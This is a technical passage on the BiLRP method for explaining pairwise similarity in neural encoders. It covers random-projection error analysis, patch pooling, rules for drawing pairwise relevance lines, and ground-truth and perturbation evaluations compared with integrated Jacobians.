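To save passes, Eberle and colleagues appended one more linear layer to the encoder, a matrix P of random numbers that maps the embedding to 100 dimensions. This cuts the passes from 16,384 to 200. It also changes the score that BiLRP explains. Write a and a' for the two original embeddings and r for the number of rows of P. The new score is

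$$\langle Pa, Pa' \rangle = a^{\top} P^{\top} P\, a' = \sum_m (P^{\top}P)_{mm}\, a_m a'_m + \sum_{m \neq n} (P^{\top}P)_{mn}\, a_m a'_n$$

If $P^{\top}P$ were the identity matrix, the first sum would be the original dot product and the second would vanish. This is impossible when P has 100 rows and 8,192 columns, but $P^{\top}P$ equals the identity on average if the entries of P are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/r. Its diagonal entries then average 1, and the others average 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{r}$, or 0.1 for 100 rows. Each off-diagonal entry adds a small cross-term between different embedding entries, such as an eye detector in one image and a sky detector in the other. The 67 million cross-terms have random signs, so they largely cancel.

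The two-feature example shows how the cross-terms cancel. Its embeddings are (1, 3) and (2, 4), with a similarity of 14. Let P have a single row of random signs. If the signs agree, as in P = (1, 1), the projected embeddings are 4 and 6, and the score is 24. If they differ, as in P = (1, −1), both projected embeddings are −2, and the score is 4. The cross-terms contribute +10 in the first case and −10 in the second, so the average score is the correct 14.

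The size of the error for Gaussian P follows from looking at one row. Let p be a row rescaled so that its entries have variance 1. Then ⟨p, a⟩ and ⟨p, a'⟩ are Gaussian with variances ‖a‖² and ‖a'‖² and covariance ⟨a, a'⟩. Their product has mean ⟨a, a'⟩ and variance ‖a‖²‖a'‖² + ⟨a, a'⟩². The projected score averages r independent products of this kind, so

$$\text{Var}\,\langle Pa, Pa' \rangle = \frac{\lVert a \rVert^2 \lVert a' \rVert^2 + \langle a, a' \rangle^2}{r}$$

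*Asymmetric Random Projections* (2019) gives the same expression as an upper bound for standard random projections. Dividing the standard deviation by the score leaves a relative error that depends only on r and the cosine similarity c of the two embeddings, $\sqrt{(1 + 1/c^2)/r}$:

| Cosine similarity | 100 rows (200 passes) | 400 rows (800 passes) | 1,600 rows (3,200 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
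| 1 | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 25% | 13% |

At a cosine of 0.8, the explained score is typically off by about 16% with 100 rows. The error is approximately Gaussian, so roughly one draw of P in three gives a larger error. Halving the error takes four times as many passes. For dissimilar inputs, 100 rows are too few, since the explained score may be half or one and a half times the real one.

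Using random signs instead of Gaussian numbers reduces the error slightly. *Bridging Dense and Sparse Maximum Inner Product Search* (2023) proves that entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{r}$ lower the bracket in the variance formula by $2\sum_m a_m^2 a'^2_m$. For the embeddings (1, 3) and (2, 4), the bracket becomes 200 + 196 − 296 = 100, which gives a standard deviation of 10 and matches the ±10 above. The gain is large only if a few entries dominate both embeddings. *Hashing Algorithms for Large-Scale Learning* (2011) has a formula for a family of distributions, including sparse ones with many zeros, and random signs have the smallest variance among them. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) states that the error with random signs also tends to a Gaussian.

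*OPORP* (2023) analyses a faster kind of projection, which shuffles a vector's entries, multiplies them by random numbers and adds them up in groups. But the projection's speed hardly matters for BiLRP, because multiplying an embedding by P takes about 0.8 million multiplications, compared with about 5 billion for VGG-16's convolutions.

### The effect on individual pairs

A reader of the table cares more about the pairs than about the total. P is linear and its outputs can be negative, so it should use LRP-0. The pass for row s of P then starts with relevance $P_{sm} a_m$ at each embedding entry m. This makes the extra layer unnecessary in code:

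```
P = random_normal(r, h) / sqrt(r)    # the same P for both inputs

for s = 1 to r:
    G1[:, s] = LRP(x1, start = P[s] * e1)
    G2[:, s] = LRP(x2, start = P[s] * e2)

R = G1 @ transpose(G2)
compare sum(R) with dot(P @ e1, P @ e2)
```

LRP is linear in its starting relevance, so each column of `G1` is a random mixture of the columns of the original factor matrix `F1`. The resulting table is $F_1 P^{\top}P F_2^{\top}$, which on average over P equals the exact table $F_1 F_2^{\top}$. In the two-feature example with γ = 0, the row (1, 1) gives 24 for the pair of first features and zero for the other pairs. The row (1, −1) gives 4 for the pair of second features and zero for the other pairs. Their average is the correct table, with 12 and 2 on the diagonal, but each single draw misses one of the two matches.

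The variance formula also carries over to single pairs. Let $f_i$ be the list of relevances that feature i has for the original embedding entries, and $f'_{i'}$ the same for a feature of the second input. Then

$$\text{Var}\, R_{ii'} = \frac{\lVert f_i \rVert^2 \lVert f'_{i'} \rVert^2 + R_{ii'}^2}{r}$$

where the $R_{ii'}$ on the right is the exact value. A pair with no exact relevance therefore still gets some noise, with a standard deviation of $\lVert f_i \rVert \lVert f'_{i'} \rVert / \sqrt{r}$. Real matches stand out from this noise in proportion to the cosine between $f_i$ and $f'_{i'}$. With 100 rows, a perfect match is ten times the noise level, and a match with a cosine of 0.3 is only three times.

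In a table of 65,536 pairs, the size that Eberle and colleagues used for most of their images, about 180 unrelated pairs would exceed three standard deviations by chance, although that level would be convincing for one pair chosen in advance. So the strongest connections in a projected explanation are fairly reliable, but the weak ones may be due to chance. Repeating the computation with a second random P takes another 200 passes and shows which connections persist.

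Eberle and colleagues report that 100 dimensions gave "sufficiently detailed explanations" and the speedup they wanted. They don't report run times or compare the results numerically with unprojected explanations. Their judgement fits the estimate above as long as the explanation is about a few strong matches between similar images, such as the eyes of two birds.

Two networks in the same study did not need a projection because their embeddings are small. The table network's embedding has 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and the digit-matching network's has 50.

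### Principal components and other choices of P

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most. Using the first 100 directions as the rows of P removes the randomness. According to *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013), PCA reconstructs the data with the smallest squared error of any linear projection. This guarantee does not cover comparisons between data points. The same review compared PCA with random projection on gene-expression data, using the 100, 500 and 2,500 most variable genes. As the number of genes grew, random projection improved relative to PCA at preserving the distances between samples.

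When the similarity is a dot product, PCA drops the part that lies in the discarded directions, which are the same for every pair of images. A feature that occurs in few images, such as a logo or a copyright tag, contributes little variance and can easily fall outside the first 100 directions. The explanation would then omit the kind of match that a user looking for Clever Hans effects wants to find. Random projection is the safer default because it blurs such a match without systematically removing it. PCA usually starts by subtracting the mean embedding, but it is better to skip this step here because it changes the dot product.

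Preserving the score also doesn't guarantee that the explanation pairs the right features. For any single pair of inputs, two rows that span the plane containing a and a' reproduce the dot product exactly, with only four LRP passes. In a network without biases, the row and column totals of the table are exact too. But the table has rank at most two, so it can hardly show which of many features matched which, and recovering those pairs takes more rows.

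*Asymmetric Random Projections* proposes transforming the two vectors differently, based on how each is distributed, before projecting them. This could help when the vectors come from different encoders, such as CLIP's image and text encoders. With one encoder and inputs from the same collection, the distributions are the same, so there is no average gain.

### Pooling before multiplying

Few readers need relevances for single pixels. Coarse-graining adds up the pairwise relevances over groups of features, which Eberle and colleagues suggest could be patches of an image, characters or words. For a group g in the first input and a group g' in the second, the pooled relevance is

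$$R_{gg'} = \sum_{i \in g,\; i' \in g'} R_{ii'} = \sum_m \Big(\sum_{i \in g} R_{im}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i' \in g'} R_{i'm}\Big)$$

The right-hand side shows that the software can pool the LRP factors before multiplying them and get exactly the same result. Dividing a 128 × 128 image into patches of 8 × 8 pixels gives 256 patches per image and 65,536 patch pairs, 4,096 times fewer than the number of pixel pairs. With 100 rows, the final multiplication requires 6.6 million products instead of 27 billion, and the software never has to build the table of pixel pairs.

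Coarse-graining preserves the total as long as every feature belongs to exactly one group. Overlapping patches would count some pixels twice, and a grid that leaves out the border would lose the border's contribution. Pooling must also keep the signs, so positive and negative scores within a pair of patches cancel. This removes noise, but it can also hide a real disagreement between small details in those patches.

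Eberle and colleagues used larger patches for larger images. Patches were 4 × 4 pixels for faces at 64 × 64, 6 × 6 for book illustrations at 96 × 96, and 8 × 8 for photographs and video frames at 128 × 128, which gives 256 patches per image in each case. For the astronomical tables, at 140 × 140 pixels, they used 20 × 20 patches, which gives only 49.

A user who wants to keep pixel resolution can store the two thin factors `G1` and `G2` instead of the table, which has rank at most r and can be computed from them. With 100 rows each, the factors hold 3.3 million numbers and take up 13 megabytes instead of 1.1 gigabytes. Computing the relevances between one pixel and the whole other image then takes 1.6 million multiplications, which is fast enough to do when someone clicks on the pixel. Without the projection, storing the factors saves no memory, because two 16,384 × 8,192 matrices hold exactly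 as many numbers as the full table.

Some summaries of the table can also be computed from the factors alone. For example, the sum of all squared relevances is the sum of the entrywise products of $G_1^{\top}G_1$ and $G_2^{\top}G_2$. With the unprojected factors of the two-feature example at γ = 0, this gives 50 + 24 + 24 + 50 = 148, which is 12² + 2².

Memory also limits how many passes a GPU can run at once. The first layer of VGG-16 has about a million neurons, and their relevances take 4 megabytes per pass. A batch of 100 passes needs about 420 megabytes for this layer, while all 8,192 passes of one unprojected branch would need 34 gigabytes. Simple implementations that copy the input for each pass also copy the stored activations, so they need much more memory.

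### Starting from the patches

Pooling opens up another way to save passes, which follows from the factorisation although Eberle and colleagues do not use it. LRP's redistribution fractions $q_{jk}$ depend only on the forward pass, so one can also multiply them from the input upward. Give every pixel in a patch the value 1 and every other pixel 0, and compute

$$v_k = \sum_j q_{jk}\, v_j$$

layer by layer. At the embedding, $v_m$ is the fraction of entry m's relevance that would land in the patch, and $v_m \phi_m(x)$ is the pooled LRP factor. One upward pass per patch therefore gives the factors for all 8,192 entries at once. With 256 patches per image, this takes 512 passes for a pair and needs no random projection.

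In the two-feature example at γ = 1, starting from feature 1 of x gives fractions of 4/3 and 2/3. Multiplying them by the embedding (1, 3) gives 4/3 and 2, the same factors that two backward passes give. For the 49 patches of an astronomical table, the upward route would take 98 passes, compared with 200 for a projection to 100 dimensions. But LRP software is generally written for backward passes, so the upward version takes extra programming. It also doesn't reduce the number of passes for pixel-level explanations.

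### The total for one input

When a heatmap on one input is enough, a single LRP pass is sufficient, the same one that tests the final multiplication. It gives the row totals because of conservation in the second branch:

$$\sum_{i'} R_{ii'} = \sum_m R_{im} \sum_{i'} R_{i'm} = \sum_m R_{im}\, \phi_m(x')$$

For embedding entry m, the relevances of the second input's features sum to $\phi_m(x')$, so each $R_{im}$ only has to be multiplied by that number. Starting the backward pass at entry m with $\phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$ instead of $\phi_m(x)$ does this multiplication, and one pass can cover all the entries, however long the embedding is.

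In the two-feature example, the pass starts with a relevance of 2 at neuron 1 and 12 at neuron 2. At γ = 1, neuron 1 passes 4/3 of its relevance (2.67) to the first feature and −1/3 (−0.67) to the second. Neuron 2 passes them 8 and 4. The features' totals are 10.67 and 3.33, which match the row sums of the γ = 1 table, 9.20 + 1.47 and 2.20 + 1.13.

If the network has biases, the two calculations give different results. The single pass uses the full value of $\phi_m(x')$, including the part that the second branch's biases absorb. The row totals leave that part out.

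Kauffmann and colleagues similarly sum over one side when they explain an anomaly detector. Each of their relevance scores belongs to a pair of pixels and a spatial frequency, so summing over one pixel in the pair gives a heatmap for each frequency.

A patch's total relevance doesn't show which parts of the other image it was paired with. A patch with relevance 5 for one part of the other image and −5 for another has a total of zero, the same as a patch that played no role.

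The single pass is still worth running alongside a random projection. It needs no projection, so one pass per image gives the exact totals for all patches under the original 8,192-entry embedding. Comparing these with the row and column totals of the projected table shows how far this draw of P has shifted the relevance of each patch. This adds 2 passes to the 200.

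## Drawing and reading the pairwise scores

With 256 patches in each image, a coarse-grained explanation still has 65,536 scores, too many to print as numbers. The usual picture puts the two images side by side and joins pairs of patches with lines. Red lines mark positive relevance and blue lines negative relevance, and larger scores get more opaque lines. Kauffmann and colleagues call this drawing a weighted bipartite graph, a network whose links run only between two groups of points, here the patches of the two images. They leave out pairs with scores close to zero.

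A grid can replace the lines when inputs are short. For the network that compares two sequences of six digits, Eberle and colleagues drew a 6 × 6 grid with one cell per pair of digits, coloured red for high scores, light red or white for low ones and blue for negative ones. A grid also works for sentences. Two sentences of 20 tokens each give 400 cells, and a reader can see both which pairs matched and which did not. Writing one sentence above the other and drawing lines between matching tokens keeps the text readable, but the lines get tangled when many tokens match.

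A Transformer may split "keyboard" into "key" and "board". Adding up the rows or columns for these pieces gives scores for the whole word. The drawing should keep the marker tokens that BERT adds at the start of a text and the end of a sentence, because they can have a lot of relevance. In one model studied in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, the pairing of the two end markers received more relevance than any pairing of word types.

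### From scores to lines

Eberle and colleagues published their rendering procedure for images in the supplement to the 2020 preprint. It has a lower threshold l, an upper threshold u (h in their notation) and a power p:

```
S = pool(R)                            # one score per patch pair
S = S / mean(S**4)**0.25               # normalise
S = sign(S) * max(abs(S) - l, 0)       # remove weak scores
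S = clip(S / (u - l), -1, 1)           # cap strong scores
opacity = abs(S)**p
colour = red if S > 0, blue if S < 0
```

After pooling, the procedure divides every score by the fourth root of the mean fourth power. This works like dividing by a standard deviation, except that the largest scores have much more influence on the divisor. Suppose ten pairs have a score of 100 and the other 65,526 have a score of 1. The root mean square is 1.6, and dividing by it would reduce the strong pairs to 63. The fourth root of the mean fourth power is 11.1, which reduces the strong pairs to 9 and the weak ones to 0.09.

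The next step sets scores between −l and l to zero and moves all others towards zero by l, so a score just above l gets a nearly transparent line. Eberle and colleagues chose l mostly to save computation, since every nonzero score adds a line to draw. Scores beyond u all get full opacity. Finally, the result is raised to the power p, which fades weak lines more than strong ones when p is greater than 1.

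They used these settings:

| Dataset | Image size | Patch size | l | u | p | Highest possible opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (Pascal VOC 2007) | 128 × 128 | 8 × 8 | 0.25 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Faces (UFI and LFW) | 64 × 64 | 4 × 4 | 0.3 | 60 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Video frames (UCF Sports) | 128 × 128 | 8 × 8 | 0.25 | 20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Astronomy book illustrations | 96 × 96 | 6 × 6 | 0.25 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
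| Astronomical tables | 140 × 140 | 20 × 20 | 0.01 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The last column follows from the normalisation, assuming that the mean covers all patch pairs in the table. The fourth powers of the scores then add up to the number of pairs, so no score can exceed the fourth root of that number. For 65,536 pairs the limit is 16, and a score reaches it only if one pair has all the relevance. At most two lines in a Pascal VOC picture can be fully opaque, because the fourth powers of three scores of 13 would exceed the total. In the face pictures, no score can come close to u = 60. With p = 1 those pictures contain many visible lines, and the low opacity presumably keeps them from merging into solid red.

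The limit also depends on the patch size. An astronomical table has only 49 patches, or 2,401 pairs, and its highest possible score is 7. With the Pascal VOC settings, even that score would get an opacity of 0.28, so u needs to change with the patch size.

### What the picture leaves out

Take two normalised scores, 5 and 1, and the Pascal VOC settings. Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by u − l = 12.75 gives 0.37 and 0.059. Squaring these gives opacities of 0.139 and 0.0035:

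| Normalised score | Opacity with p = 1 | Opacity with p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.0035 |
| Ratio of the two | 6.3 | 40 |

One score is five times the other, but its line is 40 times as opaque. An ordinary screen has 256 levels per colour channel, so an opacity of 0.0035 changes a channel by less than one level. The effective threshold is therefore about 1.05, well above l = 0.25.

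Suppose a table has 100 pairs with a normalised score of 5, another 3,036 with a score of 1, and zeros everywhere else. (The fourth powers add up to 65,536, as they should.) The strong pairs contribute 500 to the total and the weak ones 3,036, so the strong pairs account for only 14% of the similarity. A reader would see their 100 lines and conclude that they explain it. The weak lines would show at best as a haze where hundreds of them cross, and the reader couldn't tell which patches they join.

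Eberle and colleagues warn that with a large p, contributions spread over many features can become "visually imperceptible". They accept this because sparse pictures are easier to interpret. A large p is reasonable for finding the strongest single match, but it can mislead someone who wants to know whether the similarity comes from a few details or from the overall texture, because it makes the few details stand out. Drawing the same table with p = 1 and p = 2 quickly shows how much the impression depends on p.

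Drawing a fixed number of matches has a similar drawback. *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (2025) presents a related method that matches locations in a hidden layer of the network, ranks the matches by LRP relevance and keeps the top 20. For the table above, this method would pick 20 of the 100 equally strong pairs and show less than 3% of the total.

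The same paper points out another weakness of lines. A neuron in a hidden layer responds to a whole region of the image, its receptive field, which is usually larger than the point where a line ends. The paper therefore propagates each match back to the pixels and gives it a heatmap in its own colour. BiLRP needs this less because its scores already belong to input patches, but a heatmap also helps the reader with a crowded BiLRP table. When the reader selects a patch in one image, the software colours the other image with that patch's row of scores. This shows the weak scores too, though only for one patch at a time.

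Lines that cross can also hide one another. The published procedure doesn't specify a drawing order, so a faint blue line may cover a strong red one. Sorting the lines by absolute score and drawing the strongest last avoids this.

### Reading the signs

A negative score means that the pair lowers the similarity. This happens when the two features have relevances of opposite sign for at least one embedding entry, and such entries outweigh those where the signs agree. Eberle and colleagues read blue lines, which mark negative scores, as joint patterns that contradict the similarity score.

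Removing a feature joined to another by a blue line can still lower the similarity score, because each feature belongs to many pairs. In the linear example at the start, the table had the rows (2, −6) and (−1, 15), and the score was 10. The second feature of x has a score of −1 with the first feature of x', but removing the second feature of x would lower the similarity to −4, because its other pair contributes 15.

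A positive score can come from two features that both raise an embedding entry or both lower it, as the two-feature ReLU example showed. So a red line between two patches of sky could mean that the encoder detects sky in both, or that sky suppresses a detector for something else in both.

The LRP factors can separate the two cases. Write $R^{+}_{im}$ for the positive part of $R_{im}$ and $R^{-}_{im}$ for the size of its negative part, so that $R_{im} = R^{+}_{im} - R^{-}_{im}$. Then

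$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m \big(R^{+}_{im} R^{+}_{i'm} + R^{-}_{im} R^{-}_{i'm}\big) - \sum_m \big(R^{+}_{im} R^{-}_{i'm} + R^{-}_{im} R^{+}_{i'm}\big)$$

The first term is the relevance from both features raising the same entry, and the second is the relevance from both lowering it. The last sum is the disagreement, where one feature raises an entry and the other lowers it. Computing these tables takes a few extra matrix products but no extra LRP passes. This split doesn't work with randomly projected factors, because each projected entry mixes the original entries with random signs and so no longer shows whether a feature raises or lowers any one of them.

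The balance of colours is a poor guide to the score because it shifts with γ and because many faint lines can outweigh a few visible ones. If the 100 strong pairs in the table were negative and the 3,036 weak pairs positive, the total would be 3,036 − 500 = 2,536. The similarity would be positive, but every clearly visible line would be blue. A missing line can mean that the pair played no role, that its effects cancelled, or that its score was too small to see.

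### Comparing pictures

Normalisation removes the scale of a table, so the picture would stay the same if every relevance were a hundred times smaller. A dot product and a cosine similarity with constant lengths therefore produce identical pictures. Two barely similar images can also have lines as vivid as those between two near-duplicates, so the lines don't show which pair has the higher similarity score.

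To compare absolute strength across several pairs of images, one can normalise their tables with a single constant computed from all of them. Dissimilar pairs will then look paler, as they should. This works only for scores from the same similarity model, because typical activation sizes differ between networks and between layers of the same network. To compare across models or layers, it makes more sense to divide each table by its similarity score, so that every relevance becomes a fraction of that score. These fractions become unstable when the score is close to zero.

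A figure therefore needs some numbers beside it:

- **The similarity score**, and whether it is a dot product or a cosine. If the explanation uses a random projection, the number of rows and the projected score belong here too.
- **The sum of the relevances**, preferably with separate totals for positive and negative pairs. A gap between the sum and the score that was explained shows how much the biases or the propagation rules have absorbed or added.
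- **The share of relevance drawn.** This is the sum of the absolute scores of the visible pairs, divided by the same sum over all pairs. Counting every pair above l would give 100% in the example above, so it is better to count only lines above a stated opacity. With a cutoff of 0.05, the share is 14%.
- **The rule for each layer**, with its value of γ and the treatment of biases.
- **The patch size and the values of l, u and p**, along with whether the pictures share a normalising constant.

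Each of these except the settings takes one line of code. The share drawn is probably the most useful, because a reader can't estimate it from the picture.

### Summarising many pairs

Each picture explains one pair of inputs, so a user would have to look at hundreds to learn how a model behaves in general. For text, Vasileiou and Eberle computed explanations for all 1,379 sentence pairs in the test set of a standard similarity benchmark. They grouped tokens by part of speech and added up the relevance for each combination, such as noun with noun or noun with verb. Red and blue triangles show the positive and negative totals, divided by the largest absolute total.

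These totals depend on how often a combination occurs. Nouns are common, so noun pairs can have a high total even if each pair matters little. Showing the average per occurrence alongside the total would separate how frequent a combination is from how much each pair contributes. For biomedical sentences, Vasileiou and Eberle instead listed the five most relevant token pairs separately for the quarter of sentence pairs with the highest predicted similarity and the quarter with the lowest. These lists are easy to read but leave out all lower-ranked token pairs.

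Images have no ready-made categories like parts of speech. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, derive categories from the embeddings. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary, and treat each direction as a concept. To measure a concept's importance, they remove it from one of the two embeddings at a time and add the two resulting drops in similarity.

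For a dot product, the importances of all concepts sum to exactly twice the similarity if the dictionary reconstructs both embeddings exactly. In the two-feature example, the embeddings are (1, 3) and (2, 4), and their similarity is 14. The importances are 4 and 24 if the concepts are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 14 and 14 if they are (1, 1) and (0, 1). Both pairs sum to 28, so the total can't be used to judge which dictionary is better.

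The result is a bar chart of the most important concepts, each illustrated with the image crops that activate it most. For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, the top concept was stripes, and others included the neckline and the contrast between garment and background. Averaging the importances over all pairs in a group gives one chart for the group. Lines between patches would be hard to average this way because the same object can appear anywhere in an image.

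Roberts and colleagues also tested whether a linear regression could predict the similarity from the importances. Across six image encoders, with 1,500 concepts, the importances explained 94% of the variance in cosine similarity on average, compared with 88% for a simpler method that multiplies the two images' concept activations. A good fit is expected, because the importances are built from changes in the score and, in the dot-product case, add up to twice the score. The fit does not show that people would recognise the concepts. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes embeddings are sums of concept directions, which recent work has questioned, and that it may miss abstract or relational similarities.

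A concept chart can show that a score is due to stripes, but not which stripes in one image matched which in the other. Roberts and colleagues add heatmaps, but these show where a concept occurs in each image separately. BiLRP's factors could in principle supply the pairs. Scaling each column m of the first factor matrix by the fraction of the first embedding's entry m that comes from one concept gives a pairwise table for that concept, with no further LRP passes. If the dictionary reconstructs the first embedding exactly, the tables for all concepts add up to the original table.

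## Checking whether an explanation can be trusted

A user has to check whether an explanation describes the model correctly before using it to judge whether the model is any good. Plausibility is a poor guide, because an explanation looks plausible when it shows the matches a person would have made. A line between two eyes may look sensible and still be wrong, while a line between two copyright tags may be a correct explanation of a bad model. Better evidence comes from artificial tasks where the correct pairs are known, and from measuring how the model responds when parts of its inputs are missing.

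### Two tests with known answers

Eberle and colleagues wrote a program that takes two random sequences of six digits and counts the matches between them. The matching pairs are the correct explanation of the count. They then trained a neural network to produce the same counts and checked whether explanations of the network's output picked out those pairs.

The network received each digit as a vector of ten non-negative numbers. Vectors for different digits were correlated, which kept the task from being too easy. The 60 numbers of a sequence went through two hidden layers of 100 neurons to an embedding of 50 entries. After 10,000 training steps the mean squared error was 0.001, so the network was counting almost perfectly. Eberle and colleagues summed each 60 × 60 table into a 6 × 6 table of digit pairs, took its cosine similarity to the true table, and averaged over many examples:

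| Method | Score for a pair of features | Average cosine similarity to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Squared product of the two feature values | 0.31 |
| Curvature | Squared Hessian entry | 0.30 |
| Hessian × Product | Hessian entry times the two feature values | 0.77 |
| BiLRP | Pairwise relevance at γ = 0.09 | 0.89 |

The first two methods found essentially nothing. If any position can match any other, two random sequences have an average of 3.6 matches among their 36 digit pairs. A table with the same number in every cell then has a cosine of about √(3.6/36), or 0.32, with the table of true matches. Saliency doesn't use the network, so its failure is unsurprising.

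BiLRP's cosine of 0.89 is clearly better than 0.77, but about 21% of a table's squared relevance still lies outside the true pattern, compared with 41% at 0.77. The best γ was small but not zero. Finding it required the true pairs, which a user with a real encoder doesn't have, so 0.89 is closer to a best case than to what an untuned γ would give. The γ values used for VGG-16, which go up to 0.5, were not checked against true pairs.

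The test also assumes that a network with the same outputs as the program computes them in the same way, which can be false. Suppose a digit can only be A or B, coded as (1, 0) and (0, 1). One encoder copies both numbers into its embedding. Another ignores the second number and outputs the first number and one minus the first number. The dot product counts matches perfectly in both cases. But for a pair of Bs, the second encoder's match comes entirely from a bias, so a correct explanation of that encoder would give the two digits no relevance. Derivatives depend on what a network computes between valid inputs, and two networks can differ there even if they agree on every valid input.

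This may favour a positive γ, which matters more than if it lowered every method's score equally. The true table has no negative entries, and Eberle and colleagues call the negative contributions in Hessian × Product spurious, but they could be real. The network has to tell correlated digit vectors apart, and it could do that by letting positive and negative terms cancel. A rule that suppresses the negative terms would then look more like the program while describing the network less exactly. Suppression could explain some of the gap between 0.77 and 0.89, but not all of it, since a large γ suppresses more and does worse.

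The second test, in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, used BERT. Vasileiou and Eberle fine-tuned it to predict how many nouns and proper nouns two sentences share, so the true pairs were identical noun tokens. BiLRP's explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the true pairs, compared with 0.62 for Hessian × Product and 0.67 for a baseline that compares token embeddings. The baseline mostly paired identical tokens regardless of their part of speech, which is enough to score fairly well on this test. Hessian × Product was more selective for nouns, but it had many negative entries and was hard to read when the sentences shared many words.

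The fine-tuned BERT followed its counting rule much less closely than the digit network did. Its mean squared error on new sentences was 0.87, so it was typically off by almost one noun, and some of the mismatch between the explanations and the ground truth may come from the model rather than from BiLRP. The two tests also support different parts of BiLRP. In the digit network, the improvement over Hessian × Product came from γ. The BERT explanations used LRP-0 throughout, so their improvement came from the special rules for attention, layer normalisation and GELUs.

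### Restoring the most relevant tokens

Real similarity data have no table of true pairs, so Vasileiou and Eberle also ran a perturbation test. They ranked tokens by the sum of each token's pairwise relevances. Then they replaced the whole sentence with mask tokens (or a neutral token for SGPT, which has no mask) and restored the original tokens in steps of 4%, most relevant first. At each step they measured the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of the partial and full sentences. With a good ranking, this distance falls quickly, so the area under the distance curve is small. They did this for each sentence of a pair in turn and averaged the results.

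The test covered BERT, mBERT, SBERT and SGPT, which is based on GPT-Neo. On the STSb similarity benchmark, the areas were:

| Encoder | Random order | Token embeddings | Hessian × Product | BiLRP | BiLRP's reduction from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 | 24% |
| mBERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 | 20% |
| SBERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 | 16% |
| SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 | 7% |

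BiLRP also had the smallest area for all four encoders on BIOSSES, a set of 100 biomedical sentence pairs, with reductions of 6% to 22%. Vasileiou and Eberle report that its advantage over every other method was statistically significant in all cases. Hessian × Product did no better than a random order for BERT and SBERT, which is a strong reason not to use it on Transformers. The gain was small for SGPT, the only encoder explained without the GELU rule, but nobody has tested whether that is the cause.

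This is good evidence that BiLRP finds the important tokens, but not that it pairs them correctly. Adding up a token's relevances gives its row total, and a single LRP pass can produce nearly the same number without computing the table of pairs. A method that found the right tokens and paired them at random would get the same score. The test also measures the distance to the sentence's own embedding, so a token can score well by changing parts of the embedding that the other sentence doesn't share. Vasileiou and Eberle acknowledge that they adapted a test for single-input heatmaps and perturbed one sentence at a time.

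### Integrated Jacobians

Another way to check a BiLRP table is to compute a second table by a different method. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, derived integrated Jacobians for models that compare two inputs with one encoder. The method starts from two reference inputs r and r', such as sequences of padding tokens, and from a difference of differences:

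$$y(x, x') - y(r, x') - y(x, r') + y(r, r') = \langle \phi(x) - \phi(r),\; \phi(x') - \phi(r') \rangle$$

Each difference of embeddings equals the integral of the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input. The share of feature i in the change of embedding entry m is

$$J_{im} = (x_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \phi_m}{\partial x_i}\big(r + \alpha (x - r)\big)\, d\alpha$$

and the relevance of a pair is $\sum_m J_{im} J_{i'm}$. The last step is the same matrix product as in BiLRP. In practice the software averages over N points on the line.

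Two inputs with the embeddings (1, 3) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 14. If both references have the embedding (1, 1), the inputs differ from them by (0, 2) and (1, 3), so the table sums to 6. The exact and approximate versions of the method handle the remaining 8 differently.

In the exact version, Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's embedding from every embedding, which makes 6 the model's actual score. They also replace cosine similarity with a dot product, because the reference's embedding is now the zero vector, which can't be scaled to length one. After fine-tuning, their best encoder, S-MPNet, had a correlation of 85.9 with human similarity ratings, against 87.6 for a version fine-tuned in the usual way. For RoBERTa, which had no earlier training on sentence similarity, the correlation was 77.7, against 86.1.

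Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, leave the model unchanged and treat the three reference terms as approximately zero. Their version works for any two differentiable encoders joined by a dot product, including CLIP's image and text encoders. They use a black image and a row of padding tokens as references. In the example, the three terms are 6, 4 and 2, so the approximation would be inaccurate. Checking the terms takes only one forward pass per reference and is always worth doing.

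The sum also depends on the number of points. Möller and colleagues measured the error for different layers of S-MPNet. With 50 points, the error was about 0.005 when they attributed the score to the tokens' representations at layer 9. At layer 7, they needed 1,000 points for an error of 0.002, and in shallower layers the error had not started to converge at 2,500. For RoBERTa, the error was only about 0.01 even at the input. So for some models, the exact sum is hardest to reach at the input, where most users want the explanation.

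| | BiLRP | Integrated Jacobians, exact | Integrated Jacobians, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explained | Original | Fine-tuned, with shifted embeddings | Original |
| Sum of the table | Score, apart from what biases and some rules absorb | Score, apart from integration error | Score minus the reference terms, apart from integration error |
| Same table for networks that compute the same function | Not always | Yes | Yes |
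| Choices left to the user | Rule for each layer | References, path, number of points | References, path, number of points |
| Backward passes per pair | 2h | 2hN | 2hN |

Opitz and colleagues give 2h backward passes for both BiLRP and integrated Jacobians, where h is the number of embedding entries, but integrated Jacobians need that many for each point on the integration path. With 768 entries, BiLRP takes 1,536 passes, which took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes on a GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory. Integrated Jacobians with 50 points take 76,800 passes.

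Many tables sum to the same score, and a different reference would give a different table that also sums correctly, so Möller and colleagues claim too much when they call their attributions "provably correct" on the basis of the sum. The third row gives a more useful guarantee, that two encoders have identical tables if they compute the same function everywhere along the path. LRP lacks this guarantee because its result can depend on how the programmer arranged the computation.

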